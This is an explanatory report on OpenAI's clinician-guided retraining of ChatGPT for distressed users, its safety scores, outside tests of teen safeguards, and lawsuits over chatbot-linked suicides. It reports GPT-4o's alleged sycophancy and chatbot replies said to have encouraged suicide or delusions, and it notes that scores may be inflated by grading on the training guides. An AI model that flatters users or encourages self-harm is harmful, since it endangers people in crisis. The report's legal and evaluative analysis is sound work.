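Many of the product measures protect only minors, but OpenAI's main change to training also covered adults. On 3 October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the models' answers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and used them to train the model and measure the results.

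| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Score before retraining | Score after | Fewer poor answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Automated graders scored the models' answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area. The suicide estimate counts users who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had claimed that August, 0.15% would be about a million people.

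That figure is rough because the signs are so rare that small detection errors can change it a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000 would produce a figure of 0.05% from false flags alone, which is most of the estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

The automated scores improved far more than the clinicians' ratings. In the automated grading, failures in the psychosis and mania conversations fell 89%, from 73% to 8%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer poor answers. The two comparisons start from different models, an earlier GPT-5 for the automated grading and GPT-4o for the clinicians, so the results needn't match. OpenAI also trained the model on the same guides it used for grading, which may explain some of the gap. The clinicians' ratings were imperfect too, since the clinicians agreed with one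 another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores out of 1 for the model before and after retraining. The earlier model scored 0.874 and 0.805 on two existing self-harm tests. It scored 0.507 on a new test for emotional reliance and 0.273 on one for mental health, neither of which OpenAI had when it released that model. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, so low starting scores were likely whether or not the company had trained harder on the problems it was already measuring.

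OpenAI also added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release tests for future models. It had long tested for suicide and self-harm. The additions addressed a gap in its checks on the April GPT-4o update.

### The scores since then

A company can still release a model that scores worse on a new standard test. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it scored slightly worse than the October model, with 0.945 against 0.986 on emotional reliance and 0.883 against 0.944 on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both drops, which the company promised to investigate further. The next month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had improved in these areas.

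Something similar happened in August 2026 on a harder test, in which another AI system plays a difficult user and responds to the chatbot's answers, and graders check every chatbot reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 96.7% of the previous default model's replies in the self-harm conversations complied with the company's policies, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

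The trials are less reassuring than they sound because few participants will be in crisis. OpenAI had warned in its November 2025 card that this leaves such measurements with wide error bars. The simulated conversations, however, are deliberately extreme, so a failure rate of 9.9% is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use.

It is hard to tell from these cards how much the models have improved since October 2025. The retrained model scored 0.976 on emotional reliance that month, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 in August 2026, but the first score comes from fixed conversations and the second from simulated ones. OpenAI also reported different emotional reliance scores for the same August 2025 model, 0.507 in its October card and 0.688 in its November card. The company advises against comparing scores across cards. Comparing models within one card is safer because they were given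 the same tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six tests for under-18s, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their GPT-5.6 counterparts in the simulated mental health conversations. OpenAI updated both models again in October, according to its *Deployment safety*.

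### Outside tests of the safeguards

Outside testers have found serious gaps in these protections. In October 2025, after OpenAI added parental controls, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers. The next month it tested the alerts to parents and found that they took 24 hours or more to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

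A year later, the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. The institute reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But more than a quarter of the time, the teen version failed to give a crisis referral in conversations that three child psychiatrists had judged in advance to need one.

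The testers also set up more than a dozen new teen accounts with linked parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked longer than that and stood by its conclusion. In separate tests lasting weeks, it received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch came within an hour of the testers raising those topics.

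Age prediction did no better. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI also trains its models to apply stricter rules when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18, so a child mistaken for an adult may get neither the teen version nor the stricter rules.

Parental controls, even when they work, help only the families that set them up. In August 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute argued, based largely on experience with social media, that most families don't benefit from these controls because people don't understand or adopt them.

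The institute's study has its own weaknesses. It didn't measure how often its raters agreed, and all the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Youth AI Safety Institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but that it has full editorial independence. A bigger problem for comparisons before and after the launch is that OpenAI was also updating the underlying models that summer. If an answer got worse, the testers couldn't tell whether the teen settings or a new model had caused it.

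### Was the model part of the problem?

Character.AI comes closest to being a company that satisfied its critics with product changes, such as age checks and parental controls, while leaving training alone. It barred minors from open-ended chat, and a few months later it and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, with no admission of liability in the court filings. But the ban may have had little to do with the agreement, since the families' lawyers had not been satisfied with the ban and the settlement terms are undisclosed.

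OpenAI retrained its models, but its critics weren't satisfied. When the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, called for transparency about how OpenAI builds the product. Its director, Meetali Jain, said OpenAI could not be held to its word if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

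The retraining, however, suggests that the fault lay partly in the model. OpenAI says in its 2026 cards that it runs its main safety tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the scores largely reflect what the model learned in training. The October 2025 results also suggest that training mattered, since clinicians preferred the retrained model's answers to those of GPT-4o, the model in the first group of lawsuits. OpenAI would also have had little reason to route distressed users to another model if all its models handled them equally well.

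The retraining doesn't prove that GPT-4o was legally defective, or that better answers would have saved anyone. A company can improve a product that was already reasonably safe, and it may have learned how to do so only after the deaths. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for Adam Raine's death. It says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it will keep improving its technology regardless of any lawsuit, so we can't conclude from the timing alone that the suits prompted the retraining.

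ChatGPT's scores improved after the retraining, according to OpenAI's October 2025 publication. This is good evidence that training substantially affected how ChatGPT answered people in distress, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have done earlier. In the publication, OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight it gave to clinicians' judgments compared with users' approval, or whether anyone had proposed similar training before the lawsuits.

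## Whether product liability law reaches training and testing

The lawsuits against OpenAI are largely about what the company could have done earlier. The Raines' lawyers give their fullest account in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed in autumn 2025. They claim strict liability and negligence for a defective design and for failing to warn users about it. Their allegations about training and testing concern OpenAI's written rules on self-harm, design choices that kept users talking, and a safety review that they say lasted a week.

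### What the complaints allege

Under OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content with a line such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its first Model Spec in May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. When users raised mental health, the assistant was then supposed to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from the Spec's "disallowed content" to a section on taking extra care in risky situations, though the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

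The Raines say OpenAI gave up a clear safety rule to keep people talking. The documents are public, so OpenAI can hardly dispute the wording, but the Raines' reading of it is open to challenge. They read the 2022 guidelines as banning any discussion of suicide, whereas OpenAI had defined self-harm content as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who says he feels suicidal isn't obviously doing any of those things. The Raines also date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another.

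The documents also do not prove how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Five days would have left little time for training on the published text. The families would need evidence that OpenAI had already been using a draft, or that it used the text for later updates.

The allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for engagement rests partly on features anyone could see, such as a memory that was on by default. The Raines infer the company's motive mostly from the chatbot's replies. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but the admission concerned an update released in late April 2025, after Adam's death.

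In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. Alice had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in March 2024, before GPT-4o existed, and her mother says it gave sound advice, including to call a helpline and contact someone she trusted. Carrier alleges in her complaint that the answers got worse as OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Zane Shamblin's parents, who were among the November 2025 plaintiffs, also blame the move to GPT-4o for their son's illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). One person's conversations with successive models could be useful evidence about training because the user stays the same, though Alice's circumstances also changed, including a difficult breakup in January 2025.

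The testing allegations are the most damaging if true. The Raines say Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May, and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They allege, "according to reports", that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week. Carrier, citing the *Financial Times*, contrasts that week with the more than six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. Someone involved in the GPT-4 tests told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

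Carrier can also draw on testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, a 2026 trial about OpenAI's change to a for-profit company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board. Toner's testimony may suggest a habit of skipping safety reviews, but it concerns an earlier model.

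The best published numbers for the Raines' case come from the safety report for GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when OpenAI tested it with single messages and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines infer that before the launch OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. The scores are consistent with that, but OpenAI published them in August 2025, and they don't show which tests it ran in May 2024.

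| Allegation | What the plaintiffs rely on | What they still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm | Its published guidelines and Model Specs | That it trained GPT-4o on the new rules, and did so to increase use |
| OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users talking | Visible features, chat logs, OpenAI's statements on sycophancy | What OpenAI rewarded in training, and why |
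| OpenAI cut months of testing to a week | Press reports, remarks by current and former staff | The original test plan, the results, and who overruled whom |
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o mainly with single messages | Scores it published in August 2025 | Which tests it ran before the launch |
| OpenAI's own data showed more users in crisis after May 2024 | "Information and belief" | The data |

"Information and belief" is the usual phrase for something plaintiffs think is true but can't yet document.

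### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the company took all reasonable care. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company was careless. Strict liability generally does not apply to services, so OpenAI has good reason to describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", as it does in the coordinated cases.

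National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls OpenAI's argument that its chatbot is not a product "dispositive" if a court accepts it. This seems too strong, because a negligence claim doesn't require a product. In California's coordinated social media cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed (Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023)). If OpenAI wins the argument, the families would lose their product liability claims but could still sue for negligence, which is harder to win.

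California's trial judges haven't agreed on whether software is a product. One judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, though she didn't consider its recommendation algorithms separately. In a later tentative ruling, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), another judge held that a plaintiff can get past the first challenge to a complaint by calling an app a product, and can provide evidence for that later. Neither decision binds other judges. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would settle the matter by treating AI systems as products.

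The best-known ruling on a chatbot came on 21 May 2025, from Judge Anne Conway in Garcia's case against Character.AI. The defendants had relied on the prevailing view that software isn't a product, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

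Conway's examples of alleged design defects were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and Characters programmed with human mannerisms. The company could fix the first three without changing the model. The human mannerisms are at least partly a product of training, and they are hard to separate from what the Characters wrote, which Conway excluded. A claim that training made a chatbot sycophantic would raise the same difficulty. The plaintiff would call sycophancy a design choice, and the company would say the only evidence of it is the content of the replies.

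Conway came closer to addressing training when she considered Google. She allowed Garcia to argue that Google made a component of Character.AI. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology and computing infrastructure, and that building the model into the app made the app defective (Goldman, 2025, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). If a court accepted that theory at trial, a developer could be liable for a model it supplied for someone else's app.

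Conway's ruling was not final, and it applied Florida law. She dismissed the claims against Alphabet and a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Transparency Coalition's *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). That headline overstates her ruling on speech, because she said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output was speech at that stage. The companies then settled before a jury heard the evidence or an appeal court reviewed her reasoning.

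### California's two tests for a defective design

If the judge in the OpenAI cases decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families can try to prove a design defect in either of the two ways the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines argue that nobody expects a homework tool to become a child's confidant and then encourage suicide, or expects its safety features to weaken during normal use. A jury could decide that without learning how the model was trained, which makes the test attractive to families but may leave training unexamined. OpenAI may object that the test doesn't apply, because in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the same court limited it to cases where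 ordinary experience is enough to judge a product's safety. Most people have some idea of how a chatbot should treat a suicidal child, but much less idea of how reliably a developer can make it do so.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors weigh how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. In *Barker* the court reasoned that much of the relevant evidence is technical and in the manufacturer's hands. That is especially true of a model's training, since outsiders can't see the ratings or the reward model.

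A family might argue that OpenAI should have trained GPT-4o on clinicians' guidance, as it trained a later model in October 2025. The danger is death. By OpenAI's figures, roughly one million users a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 10% of them got one poor answer each (a made-up rate), there would be 100,000 poor answers a week. By the clinicians' ratings, the retrained model gave 52% fewer poor answers on suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, so the same training would have prevented about 52,000 of them a week. Most poor answers don't lead to an injury, but a jury could reasonably think the number matters.

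Feasibility is probably the family's strongest point. OpenAI retrained a model this way 17 months after it launched GPT-4o, and training chatbots on people's example answers and ratings was already common. But California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, although the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Whether jurors learn about the October 2025 retraining could therefore depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

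OpenAI would have to provide evidence of the costs, including clinicians' time, computing and any delay to the launch. It could also point to disadvantages for users. In October 2025 Altman wrote that caution over mental health had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. A jury might give that little weight against a risk of death. It might give more weight to evidence that the new training made the model worse at supporting people in distress, but the clinicians' ratings suggest that the model got better at this.

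The Raines' preferred alternative, an outright refusal to discuss suicide, looks weaker on this test because it could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The Raines cite an open letter from clinicians who asked instead for an immediate message explaining that the chatbot isn't human and directing the user to people who can help.

The question of cause comes before any of this weighing. It is hard to prove that a particular training choice led to a particular conversation, because a chatbot's replies aren't written into its code. National Law Review also raises this problem. Families might avoid part of it by treating the whole released model as the design. They could then run the same messages through GPT-4o and a retrained model many times and compare the answers. This could show that a different design would probably have answered differently, though not what happened inside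 either model.

### Whether failing to test is a wrong in itself

The Raines allege failure to test as part of their negligence claim, not as a separate claim. They say a company using ordinary care would have tested GPT-4o thoroughly before selling it. Many US courts also treat poor testing as part of a negligence or failure-to-warn claim.

Even if the family proved that OpenAI tested for only a week, to win they would still have to show that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations with distressed users, that those tests would have revealed the problem, that the company would then have changed or delayed the model, and that this would probably have saved Adam. The 73.5% score supports the claim that tests would have revealed the problem, because even a fairly short multi-turn test found failures that single messages had missed.

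A longer review of the same kind might also have missed the problem. The Raines quote members of OpenAI's preparedness team as saying the testing had been "squeezed", but that team assesses catastrophic risks, not emotional dependence. A year later, OpenAI still had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It has also released newer models after finding that they scored worse on mental health, so a bad result might not have stopped the launch.

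Testing matters less to a strict liability claim over design, because jurors judge the product and not the care that went into it. For failure to warn, though, a company in California is responsible for dangers that were "known or knowable" with the scientific knowledge of the time, so it can't avoid liability simply by not looking for them.

If the Raines win, evidence of rushed testing could also increase what OpenAI pays. They are seeking punitive damages for "conscious disregard" of users' safety, and proof that an executive overruled worried safety staff would be strong evidence of that.

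If a company finds a problem in testing and releases the model anyway, the test results can be used as evidence against it. In the Florida case, Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA, and Conway accepted that they could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Even so, *National Law Review* expects companies with thorough, documented testing to do better in court than those without it, which seems right if they act on the results.

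### The defences

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot company could invoke it by arguing that its model only recombines text written by others. The families respond that ChatGPT composed the replies itself, so no other user posted them. According to *National Law Review*, the defence is very unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs in social media cases have got around it by focusing on design features. The defence is especially weak against a claim about training, because the developer did the training.

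The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Character.AI's lawyers cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide, according to AEI, a US think tank. They also argued that Garcia's demands would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises Conway for giving the issue only "a cursory analysis". The criticism has some merit, since people plainly read a chatbot's replies as messages.

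Conway questioned whether any human had chosen to express those messages. She relied on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's expressive choice from an AI that makes the judgment itself. The more closely training makes a chatbot follow its developer's written rules, the more its replies look like the developer's own expression. But it also becomes harder for the developer to deny that the replies result from its design.

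The families also respond, more narrowly, that they are suing over design, not ideas. That argument works well for age checks and memory but less well for sycophancy, because a court would still have to decide that the model agreed with the user too much.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that it wasn't liable for Adam's death, partly because he had misused ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company pointed to its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" in a statement that PC Gamer quoted, and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot the way the company had programmed it to work.

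The misuse argument looks weak as a complete defence, because a manufacturer has to allow for misuse that it can reasonably foresee. OpenAI had written detailed rules for conversations about self-harm, so it expected users to have them. A jury could still assign Adam some of the fault and reduce the damages. The terms-of-service argument is weaker still in the case of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son and never used the chatbot herself.

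OpenAI's strongest argument in the Raine case is probably about causation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and the chatbot directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. He also said that he had reached out to people around him and been ignored. OpenAI says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

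Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though there are exceptions. The Raines argue that the design was a "substantial factor" in their son's death, which need not be the only cause. Even a hundred referrals wouldn't settle the matter if the chatbot encouraged him at other times. Their evidence that the February 2025 Model Spec made things worse is weaker. They say his chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. He may have written more because the model changed, or because he was becoming more unwell. Only a comparison with other users, or between models, could help show which.

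OpenAI also argues in some cases that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A woman is suing the company in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

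The plaintiffs can reply that the company only needed to foresee a general kind of harm. Conway accepted a version of this argument in Garcia's case. Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it, and Garcia had alleged that the companies knew the risks. Conway rejected the idea that Character Technologies had taken custody of Sewell in the way a hospital does. The foreseeability argument is harder for OpenAI to resist in later deaths, such as that of Alice Carrier, who died two months after the company had publicly withdrawn an update for being sycophantic. Violence against a third person is still harder to foresee than harm to a user who keeps talking about suicide.

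### The rulings of 2026

The main federal ruling of 2026 in the OpenAI cases didn't settle any of these questions. Emily Lyons, who represents the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, alleges that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its safety protocols before launching GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted her suit to give way to the state case over the death of Soelberg's mother, Suzanne Adams. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April in a five-page ruling, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

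Federal courts can defer to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal. A model's encouragement of delusions could have led to Soelberg's suicide but not his mother's death, or to her death but not his suicide. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether OpenAI tested it properly. Both suits include the same kinds of claim, so a state judge and a federal judge could reach different conclusions about the same model.

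As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on whether the complaints in the coordinated California cases are legally sound. The February order that joined the cases froze all challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. It also barred discovery motions, but the San Francisco Superior Court still required the parties to keep negotiating in good faith over what they had to hand over.

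## What discovery can reveal and what courts can order

Most of what the Raines still have to prove about GPT-4o depends on records that only OpenAI holds. Discovery is the families' main way of getting them.

### The records that matter

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so the families would learn more from the unpublished drafts. Drafts and staff comments could show when the company decided that ChatGPT should stay in a conversation about suicide, and who objected. The families would also need OpenAI's instructions to its raters to find out whether the Model Spec's rules were used in training.

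Records of the reward design would come closest to explaining why GPT-4o behaved as it did. They include the raters' choices, the signals OpenAI combined and the weight it gave each one. Even a small increase in the weight on users' approval can make a validating answer score higher than the alternatives, so a record of such an increase and the reason for it would be much better evidence of a design choice than chat logs. Developers also often compare versions of a model trained with and without a new signal, and records of those comparisons could show whether staff saw sycophancy rise.

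The original test plan and the log of tests that staff ran are the key records for checking the claim that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week. The test results would also show whether anyone had tried long conversations with distressed users. Launch approvals would show who signed off on the release and what they had read. Staff messages could show whether Altman overruled people who wanted more time.

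The most useful evidence may be GPT-4o itself. If OpenAI kept the versions that Adam used, experts could compare those versions' answers with a later model's. OpenAI would probably ask to see the comparisons that didn't help the families. Duane Morris (2024) reported that a federal magistrate judge in California ordered authors in a copyright case to hand over their account settings and the prompts and outputs they had left out of their complaint. The district judge later narrowed that order to protect the lawyers' preparation for trial.

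Discovery can only produce what a company wrote down. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies are ending research into the risks of their designs because it creates legal and reputational risk. It cites examples from tobacco and social media in which companies or their lawyers steered researchers away from certain topics. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy before April 2025, so there may be no sycophancy test results for GPT-4o's launch. The families would then have evidence that OpenAI did not test for the problem, which is weaker than evidence that executives ignored a warning.

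### Who gets to read them

A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. If lawyers took part in a launch review, OpenAI may claim this protection for some of the review's records.

Trade secrets get weaker protection. A judge usually makes the company hand them over but issues a protective order limiting who may read them and how they may be used. These limits have been strict in copyright suits against OpenAI. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which the court let OpenAI keep the size and technical specifications of a training dataset under seal. In the *New York Times* case, the plaintiffs could inspect ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. OpenAI would have at least as much reason to guard its reward design, which competitors could copy.

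Documents that the two sides exchange in discovery don't normally go into the court's public file. In California, a judge needs strong reasons to seal a document once a party uses it at trial or to seek a ruling on the merits, but that rule doesn't cover discovery disputes. Documents can take years to become public. The federal social media litigation began in 2022, and Chapman and colleagues cite internal Meta and TikTok exhibits from it that were partly unsealed in early 2026, after the plaintiffs had used them to argue that their claims should go to trial.

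Confidentiality can even keep a parent from reading her child's conversations. In September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified at what Tech Policy Press called the first major congressional hearing on chatbot safety. "I have not been allowed to see my own child's last final words," Garcia said, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. She said Character.AI had claimed the messages were confidential trade secrets. Her lawyers, however, had access to all of Sewell's logs, according to Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*.

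The trade-secret claim seems much weaker for a boy's messages than for reward weights. A long chat log might help a competitor imitate the model, but a judge could let a mother read the log and forbid her to share it. Garcia's experience shows that a plaintiff's lawyers can read evidence that their client, other parents and researchers can't.

### What the coordinated cases have produced so far

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* has produced little public evidence about training or testing. The San Francisco Superior Court's February order left the parties to negotiate the exchange of documents. As of early December, there appears to be no public order requiring OpenAI to hand over training or testing records, and no public trial date.

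Coordination should make discovery more efficient. The cases came from several counties, including Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego, and share the allegation that GPT-4o is defective, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. So the families can use one set of records about the model, and an engineer may have to testify only once. But a single ruling restricting access could affect all the families.

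The most revealing sworn testimony so far about OpenAI's safety reviews came from *Musk v. Altman*, a dispute over the company's structure. Congress can also seek records. Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and Snap for all their communications about chatbot policies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. A senator's letter doesn't have the force of a court order, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

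### How a case can end first

Garcia's case ended before a jury heard any evidence. On 6 January 2026, the parties to a Texas suit against Character Technologies asked a federal court to pause the case. They had reached a settlement that they expected to resolve similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings on Character.AI and Google's settlements with the families contained no settlement terms or admission of liability.

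Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Character.AI promised to change how it trains or tests its models, or whether the families may discuss what their lawyers found. The settlements don't show that the allegations were true, since companies also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. The public's main loss is probably evidence about Google, because a trial could have examined what its staff knew about the technology behind Character.AI.

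Arbitration can also keep a case out of public view, because it is private and usually involves less exchange of documents than a court case. Many companies require it in their terms of service. Another mother told the senators that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, where she could expect a payout of $100, Ars Technica reported. But in October 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas let a minor's claims against Character Technologies go ahead in court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause didn't cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

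Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). As of August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

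A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, including discovery. People with injury claims then usually compete with other unsecured creditors for whatever money is left after secured lenders are paid. They can ask the bankruptcy court to lift the pause, and a wrongful death claim can still go to trial in a federal district court. But a verdict is worth little if the company can't pay it. The company's early filings didn't address how it would handle the lawsuits, and any family still waiting for its January settlement money may have become a creditor too.

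The pause doesn't normally protect other defendants, so someone with a new claim could still bring it against Google. It also doesn't generally stop states from enforcing their laws, although they may struggle to collect penalties. Dozens of attorneys general reserved the right to object to a sale of the company on safety and privacy grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

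Bankruptcy can interrupt a lawsuit over AI training. Voice actors had accused the voice-cloning company Lovo of training on their voices without permission. In May 2026 a federal judge paused the case because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy, less than three weeks before a hearing on whether the claims could proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

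Bankruptcy can lead to lost evidence, which is harder to remedy than delay. A bankrupt company still has to keep records that it knows are relevant to a lawsuit, but many of Character.AI's employees have quit, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites 404 Media's account of a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Adams also told the court that the company had saved money by post-training open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. The people who built the models of 2023 and 2024 may therefore be gone, and a buyer would have little commercial reason to preserve those models. Adams's declaration is a rare sworn statement about how Character.AI trains its chatbots, though he made it to explain the company's finances.

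### What the families asked judges to order

Garcia and the Raines asked for damages and for changes in the companies' conduct. The table classifies the main requests in their original complaints.

| Case | Request | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Records of where training data came from | Training |
| Garcia | Limits on collecting minors' data and using it to train models | Training |
| Garcia | Algorithmic disgorgement, the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data | Training |
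| Garcia | Filters on harmful messages from users and the chatbot | Product |
| Garcia | Warnings that the app isn't suitable for minors | Product |
| Raine | Age verification | Product |
| Raine | Parental consent and parental controls | Product |
| Raine | An automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm | Product |
| Raine | Alerts to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Product |
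| Raine | Hard-coded refusals that users can't get around | Product, possibly training |
| Raine | Warnings about psychological dependence | Product |
| Raine | No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Product |
| Raine | Quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor | Depends on what the order covers |

The Raines allege far more about training and testing than Garcia does, but she asked for more control over training. Her requests mostly concern the training data and wouldn't directly change which responses a reward model scores highly. Neither family asked for particular tests before a release. The audits the Raines requested could cover testing records only if the judge ordered something that couldn't be checked without them. Because Garcia settled, no judge ruled on whether her requests were justified.

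Injunctions are meant to prevent future harm, which makes them awkward for a bereaved family to seek. In federal court, plaintiffs must show a real threat that the defendant will harm them again, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). A parent whose child has died may struggle to show that. The Raines are in state court and rely partly on California's unfair competition law, which allows orders that protect the public, but they still have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they want stopped.

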